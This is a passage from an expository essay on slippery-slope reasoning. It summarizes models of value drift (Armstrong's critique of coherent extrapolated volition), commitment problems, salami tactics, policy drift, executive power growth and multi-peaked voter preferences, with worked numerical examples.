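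In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, Dong (2025) studies rules under which a minor lapse triggers a full relapse. In the model, a consumer with low past use needs such a rule to escape excessive use later, while one with heavy past use can't escape at all. Among equilibria in which choices depend only on the present situation, any without a bright-line rule is Pareto-dominated by one with such a rule, meaning that the change would benefit at least one of the consumer's selves and harm none. The consumer's selves therefore share a reason to prefer a rule, whereas Gandhi's selves, despite having no present bias, have no pattern that all of them would choose.

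### Steps that each self wants

A chain of value changes can happen without anyone paying for them. In *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013), Stuart Armstrong imagines changing his own values in six steps, each of which he wants at the time. Armstrong 1 wants to be more altruistic. Later versions extend their concern to all humans equally, then to all sentient creatures, all living things, all worthwhile things and finally everything. Armstrong 7 is upset that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

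The post is an objection to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. Armstrong worries that we might trust an improved version of ourselves to act well, but not to choose well what to become next.

An idealised agent would be less likely to begin this series of changes, because it would normally want something in return for changing its utility function. Some of the steps also depend on poor reasoning. Armstrong 4 extends his concern to all living things partly because the boundary of sentience is unclear, and Armstrong 5 treats the boundary of life in the same way. One commenter objected that an unclear boundary doesn't make all living things equally sentient. But an agent could still want a change in its values as an end in itself, and it would then face the same problem as Gandhi.

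Armstrong considers the reply that he should accept the values of Armstrong 7 because he would reach them by a path he wanted to follow. He answers that he has to change the path now that he knows where it leads, but he isn't sure which part to give up. One commenter would forbid the first step, while another would forbid the last.

Where a chain of foresighted selves stops depends on how many further steps each version would welcome. Suppose each welcomes up to three, but not four. Armstrong 4, 5 and 6 will all go on to become Armstrong 7. Armstrong 3 is four steps from Armstrong 7, so he refuses to continue, and Armstrong 1 can safely take the two steps to Armstrong 3. If each version welcomed only two further steps, Armstrong 4 would refuse to continue. Armstrong 1 would then refuse to begin, because he would end up as Armstrong 4, three steps away.

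One commenter proposed judging the first change by all the changes that would follow it, as a foresighted agent does. The same commenter saw a drawback, since a committed racist would then never accept a non-racist version of his values. Another compared Armstrong to children who decide not to grow up because adults care more about work than play.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the later versions know more or merely have different goals. If a later version differs only because it has learned relevant facts, an earlier version that wants its own goals achieved has good reason to defer to it, but a change in goals gives it no such reason. The racist may be wrong to refuse, but if his beliefs are already accurate, his mistake is in his values, and foresight won't correct it.

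As a compromise, the commenter who raised the case of the racist suggested allowing only two or three steps between a person's present values and the values the AI acts on. A fixed limit would stop Armstrong's chain of changes, as an enforceable limit on pills would stop Gandhi's. But the commenter would also let the extrapolated version of the person change the limit later. Armstrong 3 might stop at two steps if he had to, but if he wants to become Armstrong 4 and is allowed to raise the limit, he will raise it.

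## Concessions that shift the power to decide

When the landowner allows a footpath, the neighbour gains the power to build a road, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Without a deposit or something like it, the landowner can't trust the neighbour's promise to leave the path as it is. This differs from Gandhi's case, where each pill changed what he wanted but left him the power to refuse the next one.

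Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. Someone who gains power from a reform can't credibly promise not to use it, so others may block the reform even if it would benefit everyone. The problem doesn't depend on bad faith or poor reasoning, because the neighbour's promise becomes less credible the more reliably he pursues his own interests.

### An elite that refuses a reform it wants

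Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, illustrate the problem with a country that can be an absolute monarchy, a constitutional monarchy or a democracy. The elite would most like a constitutional monarchy, perhaps because a middle class with secure rights invests more and pays more tax. But a constitutional monarchy also gives the middle class the power to choose the next regime, and it would choose democracy, which the elite likes least. Some illustrative payoffs per year are:

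| Regime | Who chooses the next regime | Elite | Middle class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute monarchy | Elite | 2 | 1 |
| Constitutional monarchy | Middle class | 3 | 2 |
| Democracy | Middle class | 1 | 3 |

A naive elite would expect to receive 3 a year forever, so it would reform and end up with democracy. A foresighted elite expects 3 for one year and 1 a year after that. With a discount factor of δ, reform is worth

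3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ)

and keeping the absolute monarchy is worth 2 / (1 − δ). The elite therefore refuses if δ is greater than 1/2. At 0.9, for example, reform is worth 12 and refusing is worth 20. At 0.4, reform is worth 3.67 and refusing is worth 3.33, so the elite takes its one good year and accepts democracy afterwards.

A patient elite refuses the reform here, while an impatient one grants it and starts the slide. Both choose correctly, as the impatient borrower did, but the patient elite's refusal leaves the elite and the middle class worse off than they would be under a lasting constitutional monarchy. The middle class would gladly give up its claim to democracy in exchange for the reform, but it has no way to do so.

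Reform becomes more attractive to the elite if the middle class might take a long time to bring in democracy. *Political Economy in a Changing World* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2015) extends this kind of analysis to countries where payoffs and political power change at random. Suppose that in each year after the reform, the middle class has a 5 percent chance of becoming strong enough to introduce democracy. The constitutional monarchy then lasts 20 years on average. With δ at 0.9, reform is worth about 23.8 to the elite, compared with 20 for refusing, so even this fairly patient elite reforms. It would reform whenever the yearly chance was below one in nine. The elite knows that democracy will come eventually and that it will then wish it had kept the absolute monarchy, but its gains in the years before democracy outweigh that later loss.

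### Which regimes last

The 2012 paper also gives a general method for working out where such a society will end up. Each state of the society (a constitution, say, or a list of who may vote) has one or more winning coalitions, which are groups powerful enough to change it. The method looks for a rule that matches each starting state with a final one and satisfies three axioms:

- **Desirability.** Society leaves a state only if a winning coalition in that state prefers the destination.
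- **Stability.** Society stays at the destination once it gets there.
- **Rationality.** Society doesn't choose a destination, or stay where it is, if a winning coalition prefers some other stable state to both that choice and the present state.

We find the rule by listing the states so that no winning coalition in any state would want to move to one further down the list. The first state on the list is stable. We then take the other states in order. If a winning coalition in a state prefers some stable state earlier on the list, society moves to the best such state. Otherwise, the state it is in is also stable.

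In the monarchy example, democracy is stable because the middle class doesn't want to leave it. Constitutional monarchy is unstable because the middle class would leave it for democracy. Absolute monarchy is stable because the only regime the elite prefers to it is constitutional monarchy, which would not last.

If we treat each self as a dictator in its own state, the method implies that every stopping place on Gandhi's slope is a multiple of six. It doesn't matter whether the next decision belongs to a different person or to the same person with different values.

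Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the rule describes what foresighted players will do if there are finitely many states and some further conditions hold. Players must be patient enough to care more about where society settles than about what happens on the way. Each change must bring a temporary loss, which keeps society from moving back and forth for passing benefits. Any two winning coalitions in the same state must share a member, so that they can't move society to different states at once. Finally, there can't be a cycle of states in which the people in power at each one would like to move to the next, as Alex did with his computers.

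#### Good changes that nobody makes

A state can therefore be stable even though everyone would prefer a different one. Both groups would do better under constitutional monarchy, where one group's payoff would be 3 instead of 2 and the other's 2 instead of 1, but the country remains an absolute monarchy. This can happen only if the state everyone prefers is itself unstable. If it were stable, a winning coalition would prefer it too, and society would move there.

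Making the bottom of a slope less secure can therefore make the first step safe. Suppose the army would overthrow any democracy and set up a dictatorship, which the middle class likes less than a constitutional monarchy. The middle class would then keep the constitutional monarchy, so the elite could safely introduce it. The army's threat would make both groups better off, even though the army would never carry it out.

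Acemoglu and colleagues apply their results to political rights and describe the reasoning there as a slippery-slope argument. Suppose the present voters would like to give the vote to one more group. The larger electorate will have a different median voter, the person in the middle when voters are lined up by their views, who may want to admit yet another group. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about who should vote, because the first extension gives the new median voter the power to act on views they already held. If each median voter would like one extension but would rather have none than two, a country two extensions away from universal suffrage will stay where it is, while a country only one extension away will go ahead.

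### Giving way to avoid a war

An elite that refuses reform loses only the benefits of the reform, because the absolute monarchy carries on as before. A country that refuses to concede to an armed rival may fare worse. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models this situation with two countries that share a territory. Each year one of them, the challenger, announces a new border. The other, the defender, either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps all the land forever. The challenger's chance of winning rises with the amount of land it held the year before, so any land it gains this year makes it more likely to win a war next year.

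Suppose the two countries each start with half the land, and the challenger's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Using all the land for a year is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and a war would reduce the defender's payoff by 1. Having all the land forever is then worth 10, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to the defender.

Now suppose the challenger demands 1 percent of the land. If the defender gives way, it has the use of 49 percent this year. It can still fight next year, when a war will be worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. Giving way is thus worth at least 0.49 + 3.51 = 4, the same as fighting, and the defender gives way. It would fight over any larger demand, so the challenger asks for exactly 1 percent. In general, the largest slice it can take is

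c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost the defender.

The same thing happens the next year, and the year after that. After forty years the defender has 10 percent of the land left. A war would then be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it hands over the rest without fighting. (Fearon's formula continues with equal slices to the end, but by this point the defender has nothing to gain by fighting for what remains.)

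The defender foresees all of this in the first year. It would prefer to keep half the land forever, which would be worth 5, but the challenger knows the defender won't go to war over 1 percent. An agent with foresight and fixed preferences therefore slides all the way to the bottom. Unlike the elite, it can't preserve the status quo just by refusing.

*Salami tactics* is the usual name for taking something in pieces too small to fight over. *Salami Tactics* (2021), a study of expanding powers, finds that the tactic is more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, reversal is unlikely, each grab is easy, the victim's fears of further grabs can be reduced, and there is more to gain. In Fearon's model, the challenger doesn't need to reduce the defender's fears, because the defender gives way even though it expects to lose everything.

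#### What foresight and patience achieve

Foresight helps the defender at first. If land had no effect on military strength, the challenger would demand 10 percent immediately and then stop. The defender would accept, because keeping 40 percent forever is also worth 4. When land does affect strength, the defender resists more, because each concession weakens it in later years. The challenger then needs ten years to take the same 10 percent, but it continues until it has taken everything. The defender values this slow loss of all its land exactly as much as losing 10 percent at once and keeping 40 percent.

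A more patient defender will fight over smaller slices, so the challenger must take less at a time. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the challenger can take only a quarter of a percent a year. But however patient the defender is, some slice is still too small to fight over, so patience only slows the slide. This differs from the elite's case, where patience prevented the slide from starting.

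#### Slopes that level out

How far the border moves depends on how much strength each piece of land adds. If an extra 1 percent of the land raises the challenger's chance of winning by only half a percentage point, the border stops moving once the challenger has 70 percent. The defender then has 30 percent of the land but a 40 percent chance of winning a war. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3, the same as keeping 30 percent forever, so the defender will now fight over any further loss, although it gave up land earlier without fighting.

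If each 1 percent of land adds two points instead, small advantages grow. With the same numbers, the challenger's tipping point is 40 percent of the land. If it starts above that, it eventually takes everything. If it starts below, the defender is strong enough to threaten war, and the challenger has to give up land every year until it has almost none. International relations scholars call this case *offence dominance* and the stabilising case *defence dominance*.

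Fearon shows that these patterns don't depend much on who makes the offers. They hold for any bargaining procedure in which either country can choose to fight each year, provided the border keeps moving in one direction and war doesn't break out. The example in which strength is proportional to land is an exception. Neither country in that example ever prefers war to keeping its present share, so the challenger can conquer slowly only if it can present the defender with new borders.

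### When the defender stands firm

The slide can happen only if each concession is small enough that the defender won't fight over it. Fearon points out that if land comes in pieces of a fixed size, a patient country may refuse to give up even one. The other country then goes to war if it prefers fighting to keeping the present border, and otherwise the border stays where it is.

Return to the case where a country's chance of winning equals its share of the land, and suppose the land consists of villages that each make up 2 percent of it. Losing 10 percent forever costs the defender 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as a war. It would therefore give up as many as five villages if it could count on losing no more, but not six. (Assume that it gives way when the two options are equal.)

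As with Gandhi, we can solve this from the bottom up. A defender with 10 percent or less will give up everything. A defender with 12 percent knows that if it lost one village, it would lose the rest too, so giving way is worth only the 0.1 it would get in the first year. Fighting is worth 0.12 × 10 − 1 = 0.2, so it would fight. War would also harm the challenger, so it leaves the border alone. By the same reasoning, the border is stable when the defender has 24, 36 or 48 percent. These stable borders are six villages apart, just as Gandhi's stopping places were six pills apart.

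The defender starts with 50 percent of the land, divided into villages of 2 percent each. It gives up one village and then refuses to give up any more. If each village were 1 percent of the land or less, it would eventually lose all of them. The defender's preferences, patience and foresight are the same in both cases. The only difference is that it can credibly threaten to fight over the larger villages but not the smaller ones.

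Refusing to concede leads to war if the challenger won't settle for the present border. Suppose the border is a river with half the land on each side, and all the land is worth 10 if held forever and 1 if held for one year. The challenger would win a war with probability 0.7, or with certainty if it already held any land across the river. War would reduce each country's payoff by 1. The challenger expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 from war, more than the 5 it gets from keeping half the land forever, so it will attack unless it gets more. But if the defender gives up even a strip of its bank, it will hold slightly less than half the land for one year and then lose everything. The defender therefore fights, because it expects 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 from war and less than 0.5 from conceding.

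Both countries would have been better off with a permanent border that gave the challenger 65 percent. The challenger would get 6.5 and the defender 3.5. But the challenger couldn't be trusted to stop at 65 percent once it had crossed the river. Fearon cites the Golan Heights as strategic territory that could create this problem.

### Why small steps are harder to refuse

The elite, like the defender of the villages, faces steps of a fixed size. It might behave differently if it could give up power a little at a time. In *Policy Persistence and Drift in Organizations*, Gieczewski (2020) studies organisations in which policy affects who makes the next decision, and finds that the patient elite no longer refuses when the steps are arbitrarily small.

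One of his examples is a town with a tax rate of 20 percent, whose median voter would prefer 18 percent. A rate of 18 percent would attract new residents and drive others away, and the new median voter would want 16 percent. At 16 percent the median voter would want 15, and so on down to 10 percent, where the median voter would be content. If the original median voter likes 18 percent better than 20, but 20 much better than 10, it seems she should leave the rate alone.

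Gieczewski proves that the rate will still fall to 10 percent even if everyone is foresighted. The original median voter can't safely cut the rate to 18 percent, but she can cut it very slightly. Her immediate gain is roughly proportional to the size of the cut. She loses by handing the next decision to someone else, but after a tiny cut that person wants almost what she wants and will choose almost the policy she would have chosen. The loss therefore shrinks faster than the gain as the cut gets smaller. If halving the cut halves the gain and quarters the loss, some cut must be small enough to be worth making. Each later median voter is in the same position, so the cuts continue.

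The result also holds when a policy directly determines who belongs to the ruling coalition, as when a country decides who may vote. In Gieczewski's example, each voter wants to extend the vote to people as far as 5 percentiles below him in the income distribution. If the law can set the income requirement at any level, the country will eventually reach full democracy through many small extensions. If the law can extend the vote only to a few broad groups, such as landowners, taxpayers or men who can read, the process is likely to stall.

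#### Patience and the speed of the slide

Patience can make this slide very slow, but doesn't stop it. Suppose policy is drifting towards 0, and the person with the deciding vote always wants it to be 30 percent closer to 0 than it is. If people dislike a policy in proportion to the square of its distance from their favourite, Gieczewski's formula for frequent decisions implies that the remaining distance shrinks at a yearly rate of about 0.75 times the annual discount rate. Covering half the distance takes about 18 years with a discount rate of 5 percent, and about 92 years with a rate of 1 percent. A historian studying a decade or two of the slower slide could easily conclude that the voters had refused to change the policy.

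The slide has to be slow because the deciders would otherwise stop it. In this example, each of them would rather keep the present policy forever than jump straight to the final policy. When decisions are frequent, the policy moves just fast enough to leave each decider no better off than if the policy had stayed where it was. A decider with slightly more reason to fear the next one would slow the slide further.

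The two results are compatible, because Acemoglu and colleagues fix the list of possible states and then consider very patient players, while Gieczewski fixes the players' patience and allows very small steps. Enough patience can produce a refusal for any given list of states, but small enough steps bring back the slide for any given level of patience. If patience increases as the steps shrink, the outcome depends on which changes faster. The same comparison determined what happened to the defender's villages, since the largest slice it would give up was c(1 − δ)².

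Smaller pills wouldn't have the same effect on Gandhi. If each pill removed a hundredth of a point and paid $10,000, his stopping places would be 5.01 points apart instead of six, and he would still stop close to the top. He cares only about his final values and how much money he has been paid, so a slow descent is no better for him than a fast one. The median voter, however, gets a slightly better tax rate until the next voter takes over, and because she discounts the future, this benefit can outweigh what happens later. Small steps can therefore lead people who foresee the outcome down the slope only if they benefit from the time between steps.

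### Authority that only grows

*Executive Absolutism* (Howell, Shepsle and Wolton 2020) models a court that reviews a president's claims to new powers and can permanently stop the growth of executive power at any time. In the model, the court never stops it, even though a court seems well placed to stop a slide because it can refuse a claim without starting a war.

In the model, the executive's authority over some area of policy ranges from 0 to 1. Each period the executive claims some amount of authority, and the court upholds or overturns the claim. If the court upholds it, that much authority becomes permanent. If the court overturns it, authority stays at its existing level forever. The executive always wants more. The court has an ideal level in normal times, but wants the executive to have more in a war, an economic slump or a natural disaster. It knows that it can't take the authority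 back when the emergency is over.

The court loses the same amount by overturning any claim, however small, but it loses little by upholding a small one. Suppose the court's ideal level of executive authority is 0.3, the executive already has 0.5, and the court measures harm by the square of the distance from its ideal. In a normal year the harm is 0.2² = 0.04. A claim to 0.51 would raise this to 0.0441, and the increase adds up to 0.041 over all future years with a discount factor of 0.9. If the court overturns the claim, it permanently loses the option of granting more authority, even in a catastrophe. Suppose it values that option at 0.1. It will then uphold the claim to 0.51. It would overturn a claim to 0.55, which would add 0.225 in harm, so the executive doesn't make one.

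As long as the court has any reason to keep the option open, some new claim is small enough for it to accept. Howell and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the executive's authority approaches 1, and the court knows this from the beginning. In a severe emergency, the court may grant full authority all at once. In the example, that would take an emergency that raises the court's ideal by 4.5.

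The court's most drastic power is a weakness because the court is reluctant to use a veto that would bind it forever. Howell and colleagues also consider a milder rule, under which overturning a claim rules out only claims at least as large. This rule can change the size of individual claims but doesn't guarantee that the claims will stop.

#### What might slow the executive down

An executive that has already gained a lot of authority finds it harder to claim more. It can deal with most emergencies, so the court has less need to keep its options open and tolerates smaller increases. An executive that had less authority last year can therefore end up with more this year than one that started with more. In more volatile conditions, the court tolerates larger increases because it worries more about future emergencies. A more patient court might tolerate larger or smaller increases, since it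 would care more about both future emergencies and the authority it can't take back.

Replacing judges also has mixed effects. A judge who expects her successor to be friendlier to the executive foresees faster growth in executive power, so she becomes stricter while she is still on the bench, whereas she becomes more lenient if she expects a stricter successor. A president who plans to appoint a loyal judge may therefore face a less cooperative court until the appointment takes effect.

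Elections provide only limited protection. In the version of the model with two competing politicians, authority still approaches 1 unless the incumbent's chance of staying in office is below a threshold, which is less than one half. An executive who may lose office has a reason not to claim powers that an opponent could inherit, but one who is likely to be re-elected would rather have the powers now and risk handing them over later.

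Whether the executive reaches full authority also depends on how bad emergencies can get. Howell and colleagues assume that an emergency could raise the court's ideal level of authority by more than 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9, on a scale where full authority is 1. Such an emergency can be extremely unlikely, but it has to be possible. If the worst possible emergency raised the ideal by only 3, the court in the example would never want to let authority rise permanently above 0.3 + 3 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.6. Once the executive had reached that level, the court would have no reason to keep its options open and would overturn any further claim. The slide would stop there, with the executive holding twice as much authority as the court considers ideal in normal times.

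## Voters whose preferences never change

The concessions in the last section changed who made the next decision, but a slope can also exist when the same people vote on every step and their preferences never change. Volokh illustrates this with gun registration. To confiscate unregistered guns, the police would have to search every home, rely on informers, or accept that many owners would keep theirs. Once owners have registered, the police know where to look. They may also get search warrants more easily, since an American court could treat a registration record as sufficient grounds. Some voters who opposed confiscation only because it would be expensive or intrusive may then support it.

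Volokh calls this a *cost-lowering* slope. Gun confiscation has followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, though he admits that nobody can be sure registration helped cause it. A first step can also lower the risk that a later one will be carried out badly. For example, a small school voucher scheme may teach officials how to run a large one, which would win over voters who had doubted only the officials' competence.

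Volokh gives the example of a proposal to put cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20 percent of voters oppose cameras on principle, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. But three in ten voters in each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. Cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent in a direct vote. Plain cameras get 56 percent, so the city installs them. A few years later, someone proposes adding face recognition at no extra cost, and the full 60 percent vote for it.

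The outcome depends on the 18 percent of voters who like face recognition but don't want to pay for cameras. Their first choice is no cameras, but if the city is going to buy them anyway, they want face recognition too, so cameras without it are their last choice. Volokh calls preferences that favour both extremes over the compromise *multi-peaked*, and he treats the cost-lowering slope as a special case of the slopes they create.

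These voters' preferences don't change when the city installs the cameras. Before the first vote, having no cameras meant keeping the money. Afterwards, it would mean taking down cameras the city had already paid for. That is a different and worse option, so they won't vote to go back.

### Enforcement and equality

People can dislike a compromise for reasons other than money. In Volokh's *enforcement-need* slope, a country where marijuana is legal considers a mild ban and a strict one. Some voters want to keep it legal, but would prefer a strict ban to a mild one that people openly break. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* gives the example of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be hard to enforce, but supported harsh enforcement once it was law.

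Volokh supposes that any change needs 55 percent of the vote and that voters have these preferences:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Mild ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Mild ban |
| 20% | Mild ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Mild ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Mild ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Mild ban | Legal |

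A proposal to go straight to a strict ban on marijuana gets 50 percent of the vote and fails. A mild ban gets 60 percent and passes. A later proposal to make the ban strict also gets 60 percent, because the 20 percent who share Taft's attitude now support it. Only 50 percent would vote to make marijuana legal again, so the strict ban stays.

The *equality* slope works in the same way. A state might offer no school vouchers, vouchers for secular private schools only, or vouchers for all private schools. Some voters prefer no vouchers but think discriminating against religious schools would be even worse. With the same vote shares as in the marijuana example, secular vouchers and their later extension to religious schools each pass with 60 percent, although only 50 percent would have supported vouchers for all schools at the outset. The slide happens because a minority of voters, 30 percent,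 objects to treating the two kinds of school differently.

The minority can be much smaller. Suppose 54 percent of voters most want a strict marijuana ban, with a mild one as their second choice. Another 42 percent want as little restriction as possible. If 2 percent want only a mild ban and 2 percent share Taft's attitude, both steps pass with 56 percent. Here, though, a majority wanted the strict ban from the start, and the two steps mainly let that majority get around the 55 percent requirement.

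### When one policy creates a reason for another

Rizzo and Whitman describe a similar process in which a policy changes people's incentives. Under public healthcare, taxpayers pay to treat people who eat badly, and people who don't pay for their own treatment have less reason to eat well. Voters who would once have left other people's diets alone may then support rules about food to lower their taxes. Rizzo and Whitman point out that these voters' underlying preferences haven't changed, but they now bear costs that they didn't before.

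This slope doesn't require anyone to be irrational, and it can divide voters as Volokh's examples do. Suppose three equal groups place the following values on public healthcare. The tax is what each group pays because of other people's diets, and food rules would eliminate it. Having neither policy is worth 0.

| Group | Value of healthcare | Tax for others' diets | Dislike of food rules | Healthcare alone | Healthcare with food rules |
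|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 1 | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Moderates | 4 | 3 | 8 | +1 | −4 |
| Radicals | 6 | 3 | 2 | +3 | +4 |

The opponents have multi-peaked preferences. They don't want public healthcare, but if they have to pay for it, they would rather have the food rules than the extra tax.

If the voters are naive, the moderates and radicals pass public healthcare by two groups to one. The opponents and radicals then pass the food rules by the same margin. The moderates, who made the first step possible, end up with their least favourite outcome. If every voter were a radical, the food rules would be a further improvement, so this slope harms people only because their preferences differ.

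Two of the three groups would now rather have neither policy, but they may be unable to go back if, for example, the private insurers have closed. Volokh describes a court where respect for precedent has the same effect. If voters could freely undo their decisions, naive voting would cycle from healthcare to food rules to repeal and back to healthcare. Social choice theorists call this Condorcet's paradox. The electorate behaves like Alex with his computers, although no individual voter has circular preferences.

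The final outcome can be one that almost all voters like less than the starting point. Rizzo and Whitman give an example in which a country first makes its welfare system more generous and then restricts immigration so that fewer newcomers can claim. Of the voters, 49 percent rank the options as the moderates do, 49 percent as the opponents do, and 2 percent as the radicals do. Both measures pass with 51 percent of the vote, but 98 percent of voters would have preferred to keep the original policies.

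### What foresighted voters do

If the moderates know that food rules will follow, they compare having both policies with having neither. They would lose 4 from having both, so they join the opponents and vote down public healthcare. This is an example of what Volokh calls the slippery slope inefficiency. Healthcare alone would have benefited two of the three groups, and the gains would have exceeded the losses by 2. The radicals also lose out, getting 0 instead of 3. They would promise never to vote for food rules, but once public healthcare existed, they could gain 1 by breaking the promise.

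This result assumes that voters get only one chance to approve healthcare. In practice, whoever controls a legislature's agenda can often bring back a proposal that has failed. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a chair who decides what to propose after seeing the result of each vote. The voters look ahead, and neither they nor the chair can make binding promises. The process has a known deadline, such as the end of the year for a budget.

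To apply their reasoning to the three groups, suppose the chair is a radical and there is time for two votes. If healthcare hasn't passed by the second vote, the chair will propose it then, and the moderates and radicals will pass it, leaving no time for food rules. If healthcare has already passed, the chair will propose food rules instead, and these will pass too.

The first vote is therefore a choice between healthcare with food rules and healthcare without them. The opponents prefer the rules, so they vote for public healthcare in the first round, even though they don't want it. Both policies pass, although everyone foresees this and two of the three groups would prefer neither.

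Ali and colleagues give an example with three voters, four policies and three rounds of voting. The legislature ends up with the chair's favourite policy, although all three voters prefer the one they started with. A single foresighted agent would never start down a slope that was certain to leave it worse off, but in a legislature a different majority can decide each step. Rejecting the chair's first proposal wouldn't preserve the status quo, because some majority would accept a later one.

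Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the chair is certain to get her favourite policy if and only if every other policy has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In standard models of voting, this condition usually fails when policies differ in only one or two respects, but almost always holds when they differ in three or more. A chair can also make it hold by adding local spending projects or cash transfers to the options.

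The result also depends on the deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast it with earlier work in which voters could reconsider forever, which severely limited the chair's power. In the example with three groups, if there is no last vote, healthcare can never pass without food rules following it. The choice is always between both policies and neither, so the opponents and moderates refuse every time.

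### When voters don't know what others want

The moderates may not know whether food rules would follow. Suppose there is only one chance to pass healthcare, and the moderates are unsure how much the opponents dislike food rules. If the opponents' dislike is 4 instead of 2, healthcare with food rules is worth −3 to them, worse than the −2 they get from healthcare alone, so they would help the moderates block the rules.

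Let *p* be the probability that the opponents would support the rules. Voting for public healthcare is worth

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

to the moderates, so they should support it if *p* is below 20 percent. Like the landowner who allows a footpath despite a small risk of a road, they may be unlucky. At a risk of 15 percent they gain 0.25 on average, but about 150 in every thousand such electorates slide to food rules.

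The uncertainty may also be about events. Volokh gives the example of a country that sends a small peacekeeping force abroad. When a civil war breaks out there, the country has to choose between withdrawing, sending more troops and carrying on with the force it has. Many voters who would never have approved a large military operation might prefer one to abandoning the mission. Approving the first force could still have been reasonable if civil war was unlikely.

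Volokh suggests that moderates who want to stop at the compromise should ask how many of their present allies against the full measure would switch sides once the compromise had passed. Asking the opponents wouldn't help in this case, because they want to defeat public healthcare whatever they think of food rules, and so have reason to say they would vote for the rules. The people who warn most loudly of a slope may therefore be planning to vote against the second step.

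The moderates may learn more from who proposes the first step. Volokh thinks voters can sensibly be suspicious of a modest proposal from a group known to want more, especially if that group understands the politics better than most voters do. He presents this as a shortcut for people with little time, but an idealised voter might use the same evidence. Suppose *p* is 15 percent before anyone makes a proposal. The radicals would always propose healthcare if they expected food rules to follow, but only half the time if they didn't. Out of a thousand cases, they would make 150 proposals that led to food rules and 425 that didn't. When the moderates see a proposal, they should therefore put the risk at 150 out of 575, or 26 percent, and vote no.

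### Which assumption prevents the slide?

Volokh's claim that slopes are unlikely in his stylised world assumes that voters are fully rational, have unlimited time and have single-peaked preferences. The healthcare voters can meet the first two conditions and still slide or refuse. They lack only single-peaked preferences. Reordering the options wouldn't fix this, because each option is some group's last choice, so some group would always like the middle one least.

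If preferences are single-peaked and stay fixed, even naive voters are safe from this kind of slide. Suppose the options lie along a line and the electorate moves along it one option at a time. Anyone who votes for the last step prefers the new position to the one just before it, so their favourite can't be earlier than the new position. They therefore also prefer the new position to the starting point, and would have supported going there directly. As long as the same people vote under the same rules, a series of steps can't take them anywhere they would have rejected as a single proposal, whether a change needs 51 percent or 70 percent of the vote.

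Under simple majority rule with an odd number of voters, the voting will stop at the median voter's favourite option. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) notes that this option beats every other in a head-to-head vote. A minority may dislike the result, but it would also have lost a direct vote.

Volokh's claim therefore depends mostly on preferences being single-peaked. Rationality matters less directly, for example because it may stop voters from deciding that a policy is good merely because it has become law. Rational voters can also have multi-peaked preferences. The opponents of public healthcare are trying to lower their taxes, and voters like Taft have a coherent reason to want either no law or a strict one. Multi-peaked preferences are especially likely when the first step has a drawback that the second would reduce, since people who opposed the first step because of that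 drawback then have a reason to support the second.

Voters also need to know that the others have single-peaked preferences. If the moderates think there is a 30 percent chance that the opponents would support food rules, they will vote against public healthcare, even if the opponents would have helped block the rules.

### Does the argument count against every change?

Critics object that people who accept slippery-slope arguments will end up opposing all change. Volokh raises this objection himself with the example of a police force. Creating one may lead to arming it, then to officers willing to shoot innocent people, and eventually to a police state. He accepts that this has happened in some places, but still thinks we have to take the risk.

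If healthcare alone were worth 4 to the moderates instead of 1, they should accept any risk below 50 percent. And if nobody would switch to supporting the full measure after the first step, this kind of slope gives them no reason to refuse that step. A critic who warns of such a slope should therefore be able to say which voters would switch and why.

Rizzo and Whitman's warnings about the "new paternalism" have met a similar objection. New paternalists want to help people overcome their biases without restricting their choices much, for instance by enrolling workers in a savings plan unless they opt out. In Cato Unbound's *The Rise of the New Paternalism* (2010), Whitman argued that such policies could lead to much more coercive ones even if policymakers were completely rational. He added that some might still have large enough benefits to justify the risk.

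The economist Richard Thaler, who helped develop these policies, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Argument Clinic* (2010) that Whitman had no evidence that the risk was real. Firms had been enrolling workers automatically for more than a decade, and nobody had required those workers to become vegans or run marathons. This is good evidence that an extreme slide is unlikely, but not much evidence about smaller steps.

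Whitman and Rizzo's *Paternalist Slopes* describes one such step. It cites a study in which automatic enrolment brought more workers into savings plans, but many then stayed with the low default contributions and cautious default investments. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so total savings hardly rose. Whitman and Rizzo expect policymakers to respond by setting higher contributions and choosing riskier investments. The policymakers in this example can be fully rational, but the workers can't be, because fully rational workers would choose the plan that suited them whatever the default was. Rizzo and Whitman's *Little Brother Is Watching You* makes the same assumption when it discusses slopes with rational policymakers. By contrast, their examples of public healthcare and generous welfare can produce slopes even when everyone is rational.

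Refusing a first step can also have bad consequences. Course notes from Pomona College give paternalism as an example, since allowing people one freedom may make a more extreme freedom seem reasonable. Rational voters face the same problem if the status quo is unstable. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that, without public healthcare, a crisis would leave the moderates with an outcome worth −4. Refusing is then worth −0.4 to them instead of 0. They should now support public healthcare as long as 1 − 5*p* is greater than −0.4, which is true when the risk of food rules is below 28 percent.

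## Earlier decisions as evidence for later ones

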